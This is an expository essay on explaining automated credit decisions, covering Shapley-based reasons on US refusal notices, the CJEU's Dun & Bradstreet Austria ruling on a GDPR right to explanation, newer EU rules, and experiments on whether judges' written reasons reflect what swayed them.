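This result suggests that even if a lender compares applicants only with those near the pass mark, one of the two baselines in Regulation B's official comments, it must make a further choice that will often determine the main reason on the notice.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that the reference should at least be close to the approval threshold. The notice is meant to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her, and to help her see where she fell short. The reference in the Wells Fargo illustration has a 1.6 per cent chance of default, far below a threshold of 25 per cent. An applicant compared with someone that safe may hear about a shortcoming that many approved borrowers share. Nair and colleagues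 had considered using the nearest approvable point, but they noted that the threshold's exact position among the factors is an estimate, and that a bank may find it hard to explain to customers why each gets a different reference.

### Two factors that count only together

Shanklin and colleagues also found a problem that remains whichever reference is used. Suppose that a short credit record and high utilization together raise an applicant's log odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent enquiries add 2.5, regardless of what else is in the file.

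The credit record adds nothing in the half of all orders where it switches before utilization, and the full 4 in the half where it switches after. Its Shapley value is the average, 2, and utilization's is also 2 by the same reasoning.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log odds if she corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit record | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
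| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help her more. She is 9.5 above the reference. If the bank approves anyone up to 6 above the reference, paying down her cards would bring her to 5.5 and get her the loan. Clearing up the late payments would only bring her to 6.5, and the bank would still refuse her. If the credit bureau has recorded her utilization wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it.

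The obvious repair, ranking factors by how much the score falls when the applicant corrects each one alone, can miss factors that affect the score. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives both factors zero, although together they account for the whole penalty. An intervention test that changes one factor at a time would miss them for the same reason.

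If that penalty is also 4, the Shapley values are again 2 and 2. So when two factors have equal values, fixing either one might solve the whole problem or achieve nothing. The applicant can't tell which from her notice, and neither could an examiner who saw only the Shapley values.

If the lender in the first example could give four reasons, it would list all four factors and the difficulty would disappear. The difficulty returns when a model has ten or twenty factors and the lender can still list only four.

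### What a list of reasons claims

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation describes the model's behaviour accurately, but a list of factors isn't a definite claim that can be checked for accuracy. Someone has to decide what claim about the model the list stands for, which altered applications would test that claim, and how to combine the results into a verdict.

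The entry "short credit record" could mean that the penalty depended on the short record, or that the short record was enough to cause it. If the penalty requires both a short record and a second bad factor, it depended on the short record, but the short record alone was not enough. If either factor is enough and both are bad, the short record was sufficient, but the penalty would have applied without it.

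Researchers have built tests for both readings. Some remove the listed factors and check whether the score drops sharply, while others keep only those factors and check whether the score stays about the same. Shanklin and colleagues show that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They rewrote eight published tests in a common form and found that they differed only in the claim being tested, the comparisons made and how those comparisons were combined. They therefore think the tests address different questions, rather than embodying rival ideas of faithfulness or measuring one quantity more or less well. The use of the explanation should determine which question to ask.

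The eight tests share a concept partly because of how they were chosen. All of them judge an explanation by comparing a fixed model's scores on original and altered inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must trace the computation inside the model would reject all tests of this kind, and would disagree about the concept as well as the details.

A list is still wrong if it gives as a principal reason a factor that the model ignores, because that factor doesn't change the score in any comparison. Shanklin and colleagues also think the purpose of credit notices settles one part of the specification, that the reference should be near the threshold. But they find no rule for dividing joint effects. The official comments neither require nor exclude Shapley's division.

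A lender could remove most of the ambiguity by stating its claim in full, such as "Of all the factors, correcting this one alone would have lowered your risk score the most." An examiner could test that claim by running the model again, but would find a bare list of factors harder to refute.

### Acting on the reasons

Even a precise claim about the model may be a poor guide to what the applicant should do. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examine explanations that name a few features and omit the rest. These include counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have led to approval, such as earning $5,000 more. They find four assumptions behind the belief that explanations naming only a few features help people.

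One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action a person can take. An applicant whose notice cites her income may find a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero. If the model also uses length of employment, she may be refused again for a factor her notice did not list.

Another assumption is that the lender's data show how to compare unlike features. To decide whether an applicant's income or her time in the job is further from where it should be, a lender needs to know how many dollars of income are equivalent to a year in the job. If lenders work this out from the spread of values among their own customers, one may treat a year as equivalent to $5,000 and another as equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for the applicant to get a raise or stay another year. Baseline Shapley avoids converting years to dollars directly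 because it measures every factor by its effect on the score. But if the reference is, say, the 75th percentile of every factor, the spread of the lender's data still determines how far she is from it on each.

Explanations of this kind also assume that the features matter only for credit. For example, advice to stay in a job to get a loan would be bad for someone about to change jobs for better health insurance.

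The last assumption is that the model is stable, responds to each feature in a consistent direction, and gives only yes-or-no answers. Lenders retrain their models, so the requirements may change while an applicant is working to meet them. A model may favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so waiting helps an applicant only up to a point. Loans also differ in price, and a borrower who learns how to qualify for an expensive one still does not know how to qualify for a cheap one.

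Lenders can address the problem of direction by constraining their models. Nair and colleagues required their model's predicted risk to move only one way with six of the ten features, so that more late payments, for example, could never lower it. They argue that every credit model should meet such conditions. The other problems are harder to address because they depend on the applicant's life. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could tailor its reasons to her only by learning about her health, family and plans, and that the advice probably wouldn't justify the loss of privacy.

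### Choosing the convenient explanation

Every choice described so far gives the lender some control over what the applicant hears. Barocas and colleagues note that when an applicant asks how she could qualify, the lender might base its answer on the interest rate that earns it the most. A lender could also choose which reasons to give for a refusal. Four kinds of reference, each with and without grouping, could produce up to eight different lists of reasons, all calculated exactly from the model that made the decision. The lender could compute them all and send the least embarrassing one.

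*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) automated a related trick. Its program searches through short lists of if-then rules for ones that closely imitate a biased model's decisions but look less biased. On real datasets, it found lists that reproduced most of the model's decisions and were considerably fairer than the model. Such a list is constructed as a rationalization, but a company could show it to an auditor as an explanation of its system. An auditor who checked the list against the decisions would find that it usually matched, and would judge the company too favourably.

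Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the law mostly requires explanations in situations where the party giving them could exploit disagreement between explanation methods. A developer debugging her own model wants to know what is wrong with it, and if two methods disagree she can look into why. A lender explaining a refusal to someone who might sue has different interests, and if the methods disagree it can choose the explanation that suits it. They think better algorithms won't solve this problem, because in realistic cases several explanations are possible and nobody can show which is right.

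This work shows that lenders could select explanations to suit themselves, not that they do. A simple rule requiring each lender to fix its grouping, reference and method before seeing any applications, and to file them with its supervisor, would prevent it from tailoring the reasons to the applicant. The lender could still choose a method that kept an awkward factor off most notices, but it would have to defend that choice on general grounds.

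Some evidence indicates that commercial tools do better than the theory might suggest. The research centre FinRegLab, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested explanation tools from seven companies in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). No tool was best for every task, but some reliably identified features that mattered to a model's refusals, which counts against the idea that such explanations are arbitrary. However, in the example with the joint penalty, all four factors matter, so a tool could pass such a test whichever two it listed.

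### The case against post hoc explanation

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, object to the whole approach. They mainly criticize LIME, a leading method among those that fit a simple model around a single case, and call its explanations "insincere-by-design".

Their example is a fictional law school that uses a small neural network to admit students based on their college grades and LSAT scores. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, but the school explains it with a straight line that fits well near the average applicant. At an LSAT score of 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires about 3.4. A rejected student who relied on the explanation would aim too low. The school could draw another line that fits her case, but that line would be wrong for someone else. Two rejected students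 who compared their explanations would find no single rule that accounted for both.

Babic and Cohen compare this to a court clerk answering a prisoner who asks why the judge denied him parole. The clerk goes through the morning's cases, notices that everyone released had a high school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner he was denied because he lacks one. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas.

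The comparison with the clerk seems fair for LIME, but less so for Baseline Shapley. Babic and Cohen also criticize SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, arguing that it too builds a simplified account that holds only for the case at hand. The Wells Fargo procedure runs the bank's own model on each hybrid instead of fitting a second model, and the values add up exactly to the difference between the two scores. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for credit refusals because a straight line may fit badly when the refused and approved applicants are far apart. Their procedure is more like a clerk who can show the judge altered versions of the file and record each answer. This clerk knows what affects the decision, but still has to choose which alterations to try and how to summarize the answers.

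Giving different people different explanations also doesn't prove that the stated reasons aren't the real ones. In the example with the joint penalty, the same fixed model counts high utilization against an applicant with a short record but not against one with a long record, so an accurate explanation would mention utilization only to the first applicant.

Other defenders deny that the stated reason must be the real one. Babic and Cohen discuss the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who holds that people affected by an algorithm are owed a justification. On her view, a bank that can't say what drove its model's decision may cite any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score or a short work history. Mathilde Cohen had similarly argued that the law seldom requires the reasons human officials state to be their real ones.

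Babic and Cohen reply that people use reasons to predict what will happen next. They imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of thick cloud but tells the follower that the gap between them had grown too wide, the follower will be unprepared the next time they meet cloud, and they may collide. The false explanation is misleading even though a wide gap would also have been a good reason to slow down. They accept that judges often can't identify their own motives and that the law shouldn't demand the impossible. But this excuse doesn't apply to algorithms, because designers can build ones whose workings anyone can inspect.

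American credit law conflicts with Hadfield's view that a sound reason is enough, because it requires a notice to disclose the principal reasons for the decision. Her view fits an appeal court better, since the court needs only a sound reason.

### Models simple enough to read

As a remedy, Babic and Cohen favour *interpretable models*, which are simple enough for a person to see how each fact affects the result. Typical examples are a sum of weighted factors and a short decision tree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that designers should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

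The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. In the law school example, the readable model misclassifies 9 of 150 applicants and the neural network misclassifies 6. Nair and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they forced their network to treat the six features consistently, though the network was still far too complicated to read. On new data, it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7 per cent of the time, against 78.7 per cent for an unconstrained network. Both comparisons use invented or simulated data, so a lender can't use them to estimate how many more bad loans it would make, or good customers it would turn away, with a readable model.

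Babic and Cohen don't want the law to require readable models everywhere, because they think this would hold back useful technology. They tentatively support a ban on opaque models where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake. They concede that a rule with 10,000 inputs would be of no use to an applicant, however simple its form.

Leonelli (2026) observes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. A lender that scores twenty numbers from a credit file can still choose an interpretable model, but it would lose that option if it asked a language model to assess applicants' bank statements.

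Readable models don't always have a unique list of principal reasons either. The scorecard whose leading reason changed with the baseline had no interactions. One of the rules that Babic and Cohen offer as examples of clarity admits students who have an LSAT score of at least 164, a grade average of at least 3.7, and a total above 3.5 when the LSAT score divided by 100 is added to half the grade average. A student with 160 and 3.6 would be rejected, and raising only one of the figures wouldn't get her in. Neither figure can be singled out as the main reason, but she doesn't need one, because she can read the rule and see that she has to raise both.

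## The European right to an explanation and a refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in court documents, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, the agency gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good. Her attempt to find out what had happened led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what companies must tell people about automated decisions.

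It took CK years to get that far. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment, but the agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to say no more. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not have understood from this how the agency had reached her score. That decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused to do so because it thought the agency had told her enough, although the agency had added nothing since the decision.

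CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out what the agency had to tell her and appointed an expert to help. The expert's list included the data the agency had used, its formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose at least 25 comparable assessments from about the same time, so that CK could test the formula. A formula made up to satisfy her might reproduce her own score, but it would be unlikely to reproduce 25 others.

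The Vienna court thought CK needed some such test because it saw clear signs that the agency's information didn't match the facts. Someone with very good credit should qualify for a contract at 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that if people can't verify what a company tells them, the company can tell them anything, and the right to information is useless. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU whether EU law gave CK the means to check.

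### What the GDPR promised

CK's rights came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Articles 13 and 14 list what a company must tell people when it obtains their data, whether from them or from someone else, and Article 15 lists what it must tell them on request. If the company makes automated decisions about people, all three lists include "meaningful information about the logic involved".

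Article 22 bars a company from subjecting someone to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorizes it, or she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71, a passage in the GDPR's preamble, adds that she should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision".

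Scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not, because recitals guide interpretation but don't bind anyone, and Article 22, which does bind companies, doesn't mention explanations in its list of safeguards. They read "logic involved" as a general account of how a system works, which a company could write before deciding anyone's case. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

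An Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court both held that companies need only disclose how much weight their systems give each factor across all cases (Górski 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). These figures can mislead the person who asks for an explanation. Income might carry half the weight overall, for example, even though a particular applicant was refused because of her credit history.

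It was also unclear who had to give the explanation. Credit agencies produce scores, but other companies usually decide what to do with them. An agency could say it had decided nothing, while the phone operator might not know how the agency calculated the score. In December 2023 the CJEU closed this gap in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to deal with someone. American law does nearly the opposite, since a lender's notice must say that the credit bureau cannot explain the decision.

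### The procedure and principles "actually applied"

The CJEU began CK's case by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to "useful" information, the Romanian version refers to "relevant" information, and the English and German words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word meaning "procedure" and the Polish version uses one meaning "principles", and the judges adopted both.

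The judges then considered the purpose of the information, which is to let people contest a decision and give their point of view. People can't sensibly do either without knowing the reasons for the decision, so Article 15 must entitle them to those reasons. On this basis the judges found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result it produced for the person concerned, citing recital 71 in support. This largely settled the academic dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles.

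Under the ruling, a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using someone's data to reach a result. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so a company can't instead describe a different method that would have been a reasonable way to reach the same result. The duty is also broader than the American one, because a procedure includes how the company used each factor as well as which factors it considered.

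The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The CJEU ruled that simply sending the person a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard. But a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for explaining nothing, and the person must at least be able to understand which of her data it used.

These requirements are hard to meet together. Any account of a complicated model that is short enough for CK to read will leave out most of the model, and the agency chooses what to leave out. The American rules at least describe two ways of picking the principal reasons. The CJEU gave no method for choosing, but it suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

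### Whether CK can check the answer

In question 3(a), the Vienna court asked whether information is meaningful only if it lets the person determine whether the decision "was actually based on the information provided". Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, would have said yes. An Advocate General is a member of the court who proposes an answer before the judges rule. He thought CK had to be able to verify the accuracy of what the agency told her, and to see whether there was an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between its method and its result.

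The CJEU merged question 3(a) with two others and rephrased them as whether CK could demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The judges answered that she could demand a concise and intelligible one. Their answer doesn't mention verification, and the judgment doesn't include the Advocate General's causal link. The judges did discuss checking the accuracy of CK's personal data, such as her date of birth, and pointed out that a different part of Article 15 already allows this. But she could not tell from correct data whether the agency had used them as it described.

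The judges also dealt with the contradiction between CK's good rating and her refusal. There may be an innocent explanation: the agency could have told her about one score and sent the operator another. The judges said that if the agency had not given CK the profile it made for the operator, she could demand to see it. If the real result differed from the one she had been told about, the agency had to explain how it reached the real one. That second explanation would come from the same company, and CK would have no right to test it either.

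Advocate General Richard de la Tour wanted CK to be able to verify the causal link, but he didn't think the agency had to disclose its algorithm, because she would not understand it. The Vienna court's expert thought she could not understand her profile without the formula and an account of the values that went into it. Richard de la Tour suggested that anonymized examples of similar cases could help her, and accepted that the information might sometimes be too limited to verify. His reason for withholding the algorithm seems weak as far as checking is concerned, because an applicant who can't read a formula can show it to someone who can.

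The better argument for withholding the formula is trade secrecy. The CJEU held that if a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because the interests must be weighed in each case and a country can't fix the result in advance.

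The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court could also check, on CK's behalf, that the agency's information was accurate. The judges also dropped that part of the question when they rephrased it, and their answer mentions only the weighing of interests. An authority that had the formula and 25 other assessments could easily run the expert's test, and Article 58 of the GDPR lets authorities demand any information they need for their work. So officials can verify an explanation, but the judgment doesn't require them to. In CK's case, the City of Vienna had already accepted the agency's account without verifying it.

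CK had grounds for suspicion only because the agency's information didn't fit the result. If the agency had told her that people with her socio-demographic profile often pay late, she would have had no contradiction to show a court. An applicant who sees only her own case can't detect a false explanation that is consistent with the outcome.

### True statements that leave out what mattered

The form of explanation the CJEU suggested resembles a counterfactual explanation. Software can generate one by making small changes to an applicant's data until the model approves her, then reporting the change that seems smallest. Górski distinguishes this from *actionable recourse*, which is limited to changes a person can make. "You would have got the loan if you were 50 or younger" is a counterfactual, but it is useless advice for a 55-year-old, who might be able to cancel a credit card instead.

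Counterfactuals suit the judgment well because they are short, anyone can read them, and a company can give them without revealing its formula. Each one is also a definite claim that an authority can test, unlike a bare list of factors.

But a counterfactual can be true and still leave out most of what happened. Take a phone operator that scores customers like this and accepts anyone with at least 50 points:

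score = monthly income / 50 + points for payment history − deduction for district

An applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, which gives her 40 points. She gets 25 more for always paying her bills on time, but loses 20 because of the district she lives in. Her total is 45, and the operator writes that she would have got the contract if she earned 2,250 euros a month.

The letter is correct, since the higher income would bring her to exactly 50. But someone with the same payment history in a district with no deduction needs only 1,250 euros a month to pass, far less than the applicant already earns. The letter leaves out that living in her district raises the income she needs by 1,000 euros a month.

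An intervention test on her income would support the operator's explanation, because changing her income alone changes the decision. Changing her district alone would also change it, giving her 65 points, but the operator reported only the income. It need not have meant to hide anything. Software that searches for small changes may well select a 12.5 per cent rise in income, and software that searches for practical advice may select it because most people would find it easier to earn a bit more than to move.

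Telling her which data the operator used would not help much. It could write that it considered her income, payment history and address, and then give the same counterfactual about income. She would learn that her address played some part, but might reasonably assume it was a minor one.

The CJEU's suggestion can also be read more strictly, because the judges referred to a variation in the data "taken into account", which could mean all of the data. The operator would then have to report what happens when it changes each item, including the district. This would reveal the deduction in the example, but changing one item at a time would still miss the penalty in the credit model, where either of two bad factors is enough to trigger it. The judges said only that the Vienna court "could" find an explanation of this kind sufficient, so national courts will have to decide how complete it must be.

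### Two newer rights

Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which began to apply on 20 November 2026, also entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how a lender assessed their creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic, risks and significance of any automated processing, and its effects on the decision.

This right covers more cases than the one in the GDPR. After SCHUFA, a score still has to play a strong part in the outcome before Article 22 applies, so a lender could argue that its loan officers treat the score as one consideration among many. As Górski points out, the Directive applies whenever the assessment involves any automated processing. The Directive would probably not have helped CK, because a monthly phone contract isn't normally a credit agreement.

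Article 18(8) is less clear about what lenders have to say. Górski lists possible readings, from requiring only a statement that the lender used AI to requiring a full mathematical description of the model. Because the wording is so close to the GDPR's, he treats the GDPR as an important guide to what the explanation should contain. If courts do the same, they will probably require lenders to explain the procedure they actually applied, and will face the same uncertainty about who can check the explanation.

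The other new right is in Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies when an organization uses the output of certain *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 also covers partly automated decisions, so it could help an applicant whom a manager rejected after reading a computer's ranking.

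But Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already does. The wording of Article 86 also requires little detail about causes. A company could accurately describe the system's role as "ranking applicants for a manager to review" without disclosing what moved an applicant down the ranking. The "main elements of the decision" might have to include that, but courts haven't settled the question yet.

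The right will not matter much in practice for some time. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted an amendment to the AI Act on 29 June 2026. Under the amendment, the main duties for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers will not apply until 2 December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* had already reported that date from the draft. Until then, companies have little reason to keep the records that a good explanation would need.

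The European Commission also proposed to rework Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package to simplify the EU's data laws. In March 2026 the digital rights group EDRi reported that the member states' first draft appeared to drop this change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Writing for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, and the two sides will negotiate after that (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). For now, the CJEU's interpretation of Article 22 still applies.

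### Justification instead of explanation

Górski believes the whole effort to explain scoring models to consumers is misdirected. Developers built the usual explanation tools to find faults in their own systems, and the output makes little sense to anyone else. In earlier research he cites, lawyers who saw text in which software had highlighted the words that mattered most to a classification were unsure what to do with it. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with. A bank that sends customers this kind of output complies with the law on paper, he argues, but the customers can't use it to protect their interests.

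Górski would have companies give a justification instead. The company would set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules that apply, then connect them in an argument that the customer could answer. Nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired or how her mind wandered while she was deciding. A Polish court that relies on an expert must give its own reasons and can't simply say that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that buys a score from an agency should have to do the same.

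He is right that a table of weights is no use to most customers, and the CJEU took much the same view of formulas. But the lawyers' confusion shows only that the tools present their results badly, and customers may still have a use for the cause of a refusal. The phone operator could have written, "Because of the district you live in, you need to earn 1,000 euros a month more than other customers." Customers could understand that, and many would want to contest it.

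A justification, on the other hand, can hide the cause completely, as the bank officer's letter about debts did. The applicant could reply that the bank's 40 per cent rule was unfair, but that rule hadn't decided her case.

Górski's example of the 55-year-old also counts against his argument. He notes that if an explanation reveals that a model discriminates by age, the applicant can use it in court. A bank that only had to justify its refusal would have a strong reason to leave her age out.

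He does care about causes to some extent. One of his complaints about technical explanations is that they are not always faithful to the model, but he wants to keep them. He suggests that a language model could use the facts of a case and the output of the technical tools to write a "seemingly convincing" justification for the customer. Because language models make things up, he would add a layer of logical rules that express what experts know about how the scoring system works.

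That would be enough only if the rules made the language model mention every factor that the tools found to be important, and the tools have the limits described in the previous section. If the rules only barred false statements, the model could still write a persuasive letter about income and leave out the district. Under the stricter rule, the lender would have to disclose what counted against the applicant and then defend using it. Defending it could be difficult, because the Consumer Credit Directive requires creditworthiness assessments to use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. A lender that had deducted points for a district would have to explain how the district was relevant to this particular applicant's ability to pay.

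## Experiments on judges' written reasons

Górski has judges in mind when he proposes that banks should justify their decisions instead of explaining them. But lawyers disagree about how much judges' justifications have to do with their decisions.

In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote that he decided plain cases by rule of thumb. In close ones, he read everything, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. He distinguished the decision from what he called the "apologia" for it, the opinion in which a judge explains or excuses a result he has already reached.

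In one patent case, one lawyer argued that a device was an invention of the highest order, and the other that it was an ordinary mechanical improvement. Judge Hutcheson announced from the bench that he would wait for a hunch. The hunch favoured the patent, and he wrote an elaborate opinion to support it. He reports that both sides accepted the result, with the lawyer who trusted intuition pleased by the hunch and the lawyer who trusted logic pleased by the opinion.

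Hutcheson thought that good judges should decide hard cases this way, and that a judge with no impulse towards a result would reason badly. But he also thought judges were limited by the need to avoid looking arbitrary. A judge therefore searches the existing legal categories for one that supports his result, and feels uncomfortable if he can't find any.

The legal realists built on accounts like this one. Schauer (2008) observes that sophisticated lawyers now tend to side with them and regard the citations in an opinion as little more than decoration. Richard Posner, a prominent appeals judge, told the New York Times when he retired in 2017 that he first asked what a sensible resolution would be, and only then looked for legal obstacles. He added that such obstacles were "often extremely easy to get around" (quoted in Lu and Chen, 2025, *Motivated reasoning in the field*).

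Defenders of written opinions reply that some results "won't write". A judge starts drafting, finds that the argument doesn't hold, and changes the result. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), a dissertation by the legal scholar Zhuang Liu, collects such statements. The appeals judge Patricia Wald wrote that it was not so unusual to change an intended result while drafting for this reason. Posner himself wrote in 1995 that reasoning that seems sound in the head may look half-baked on paper. His two remarks are compatible, because writing screens out only results that no respectable argument supports.

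Schauer offered a different defence in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, which treats a court's stated reason as a provisional commitment to decide later cases the same way. Jeremy Waldron goes further and holds that the rule of law always obliges courts to state a general norm, as Stevens (2020) notes in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*

Both defences apply best to full opinions that bind later courts. Brown, Ford and colleagues (2022) found in *Is Unpublished Unequal?* that American federal judges resolved more than 87 per cent of appeals over five years through unpublished opinions, which set no precedent and typically give only brief reasoning.

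### One appeal, two defendants

Experimenters can use interventions to test whether opinions name what influenced the judge's decision. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal.

*Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann 2019), which later used the same case, describes it in detail. The real defendant, Momčilo Perišić, was Yugoslavia's highest-ranking general for much of the Bosnian War. He organized support for the Bosnian Serb army, knowing that it was committing war crimes. The legal question was whether someone aids and abets a war crime by making any substantial contribution to it, or only by giving help "specifically directed" at the crime. The trial chamber convicted Perišić in 2011, but the appeals chamber reversed the conviction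 in 2013 because his help had gone to the general war effort.

The case suited an experiment because hardly any national judge knows this area of law, so the researchers could alter the materials without arousing suspicion. They wrote new briefs confined to the single legal question, and independently varied the precedent and the defendant. The precedent was an earlier decision that either weakly favoured or weakly disfavoured the defendant. Some judges were given a sympathetic defendant and others an unsympathetic one. According to Bownds (2017), the two men differed in nationality, biography and attitude, none of which bears on what "aiding and abetting" means.

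The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often than the other defendant's, a difference of 45 per cent. That figure almost certainly means percentage points, because Spamann and Klöhn report that chance would produce such a difference less than one time in a hundred, and with about 16 judges per defendant, a gap much below 40 points would not have met that standard. Law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

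None of the judges' written reasons mentioned the defendant's characteristics. They discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy.

Each judge saw only one defendant, so the experiment can't show which judges would have decided differently with the other. Ignoring sampling error, a gap of 45 points means that at least 45 per cent of judges would have done so. Normally, a mention rate couldn't be calculated from this, because the judges who mentioned a factor might not be the ones it swayed. Here no judge mentioned the factor, so the rate is zero regardless of which judges it swayed.

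The opinions' discussion of the precedent is weaker evidence of rationalization. The researchers deliberately chose a weak precedent, and 32 judges are too few to rule out a modest effect. A judge also has to address a precedent that the losing side relies on, even if it didn't influence her, so discussing it is not a claim that it settled the case.

The results also don't show whether the judges knew that the defendant's character was influencing their decisions. When Liu asked judges in a later experiment how often their feelings about litigants influenced their decisions, 12.5 per cent said never and 61 per cent said only in extreme circumstances. Judges might give these answers because they don't notice such influences or because they would rather not admit to them.

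### Larger samples and other cases

Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, ran an expanded version with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. They added a precedent that strongly favoured the defendant. They also asked each judge to set a prison sentence after seeing a short, medium or long one, to test whether an arbitrary figure would move the judge's sentence towards it.

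Precedent had a barely detectable effect. Spamann and colleagues estimated that it had a smaller effect than the defendant's irrelevant traits or the arbitrary figure, and they could rule out a much larger one. Judges' written reasons differed between countries, but the differences did not match the familiar division between common-law systems, which officially treat precedent as binding, and civil-law systems, which officially rely on codes.

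This study strengthens the finding that the precedent had little effect. It is less useful for judging how much the defendant's character matters, because an effect can be larger than a barely detectable one and still not be large.

The best evidence against a large sympathy effect comes from Klerman and Spamann (2022). In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, they registered their analysis plan in advance and gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. In a 2021 version of the paper, they also report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. Perhaps those judges thought that injured people should recover their full losses, whichever party was more likeable. If so, a factor outside the rules still influenced them, but it was not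 the sympathy that the experimenters had varied.

Other studies do find that sympathy affects decisions. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave judges short descriptions of cases and changed legally irrelevant facts about the people involved. According to Liu's summary, these changes strongly affected the judges' decisions. Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, found the same bias in two experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. The bias was smaller when participants were instructed to follow the plain meaning of the law. The effect may well vary with the case, since a general accused of helping to commit atrocities probably arouses stronger feelings than the parties to a car accident. The first experiment may also have overestimated the effect, as small experiments with striking results often do.

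A sceptic can object that these experiments are artificial, because nobody goes to prison, the judges have no colleagues to persuade, and real appeals take months. An American judge may also care less about a precedent from a tribunal in The Hague than about one from her own circuit, because ignoring her circuit's precedent could get her reversed. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges can plausibly tell us about real courts. The war crimes experiment is among the better ones by that standard, since the judges had full briefs, a trial judgment and most of an hour.

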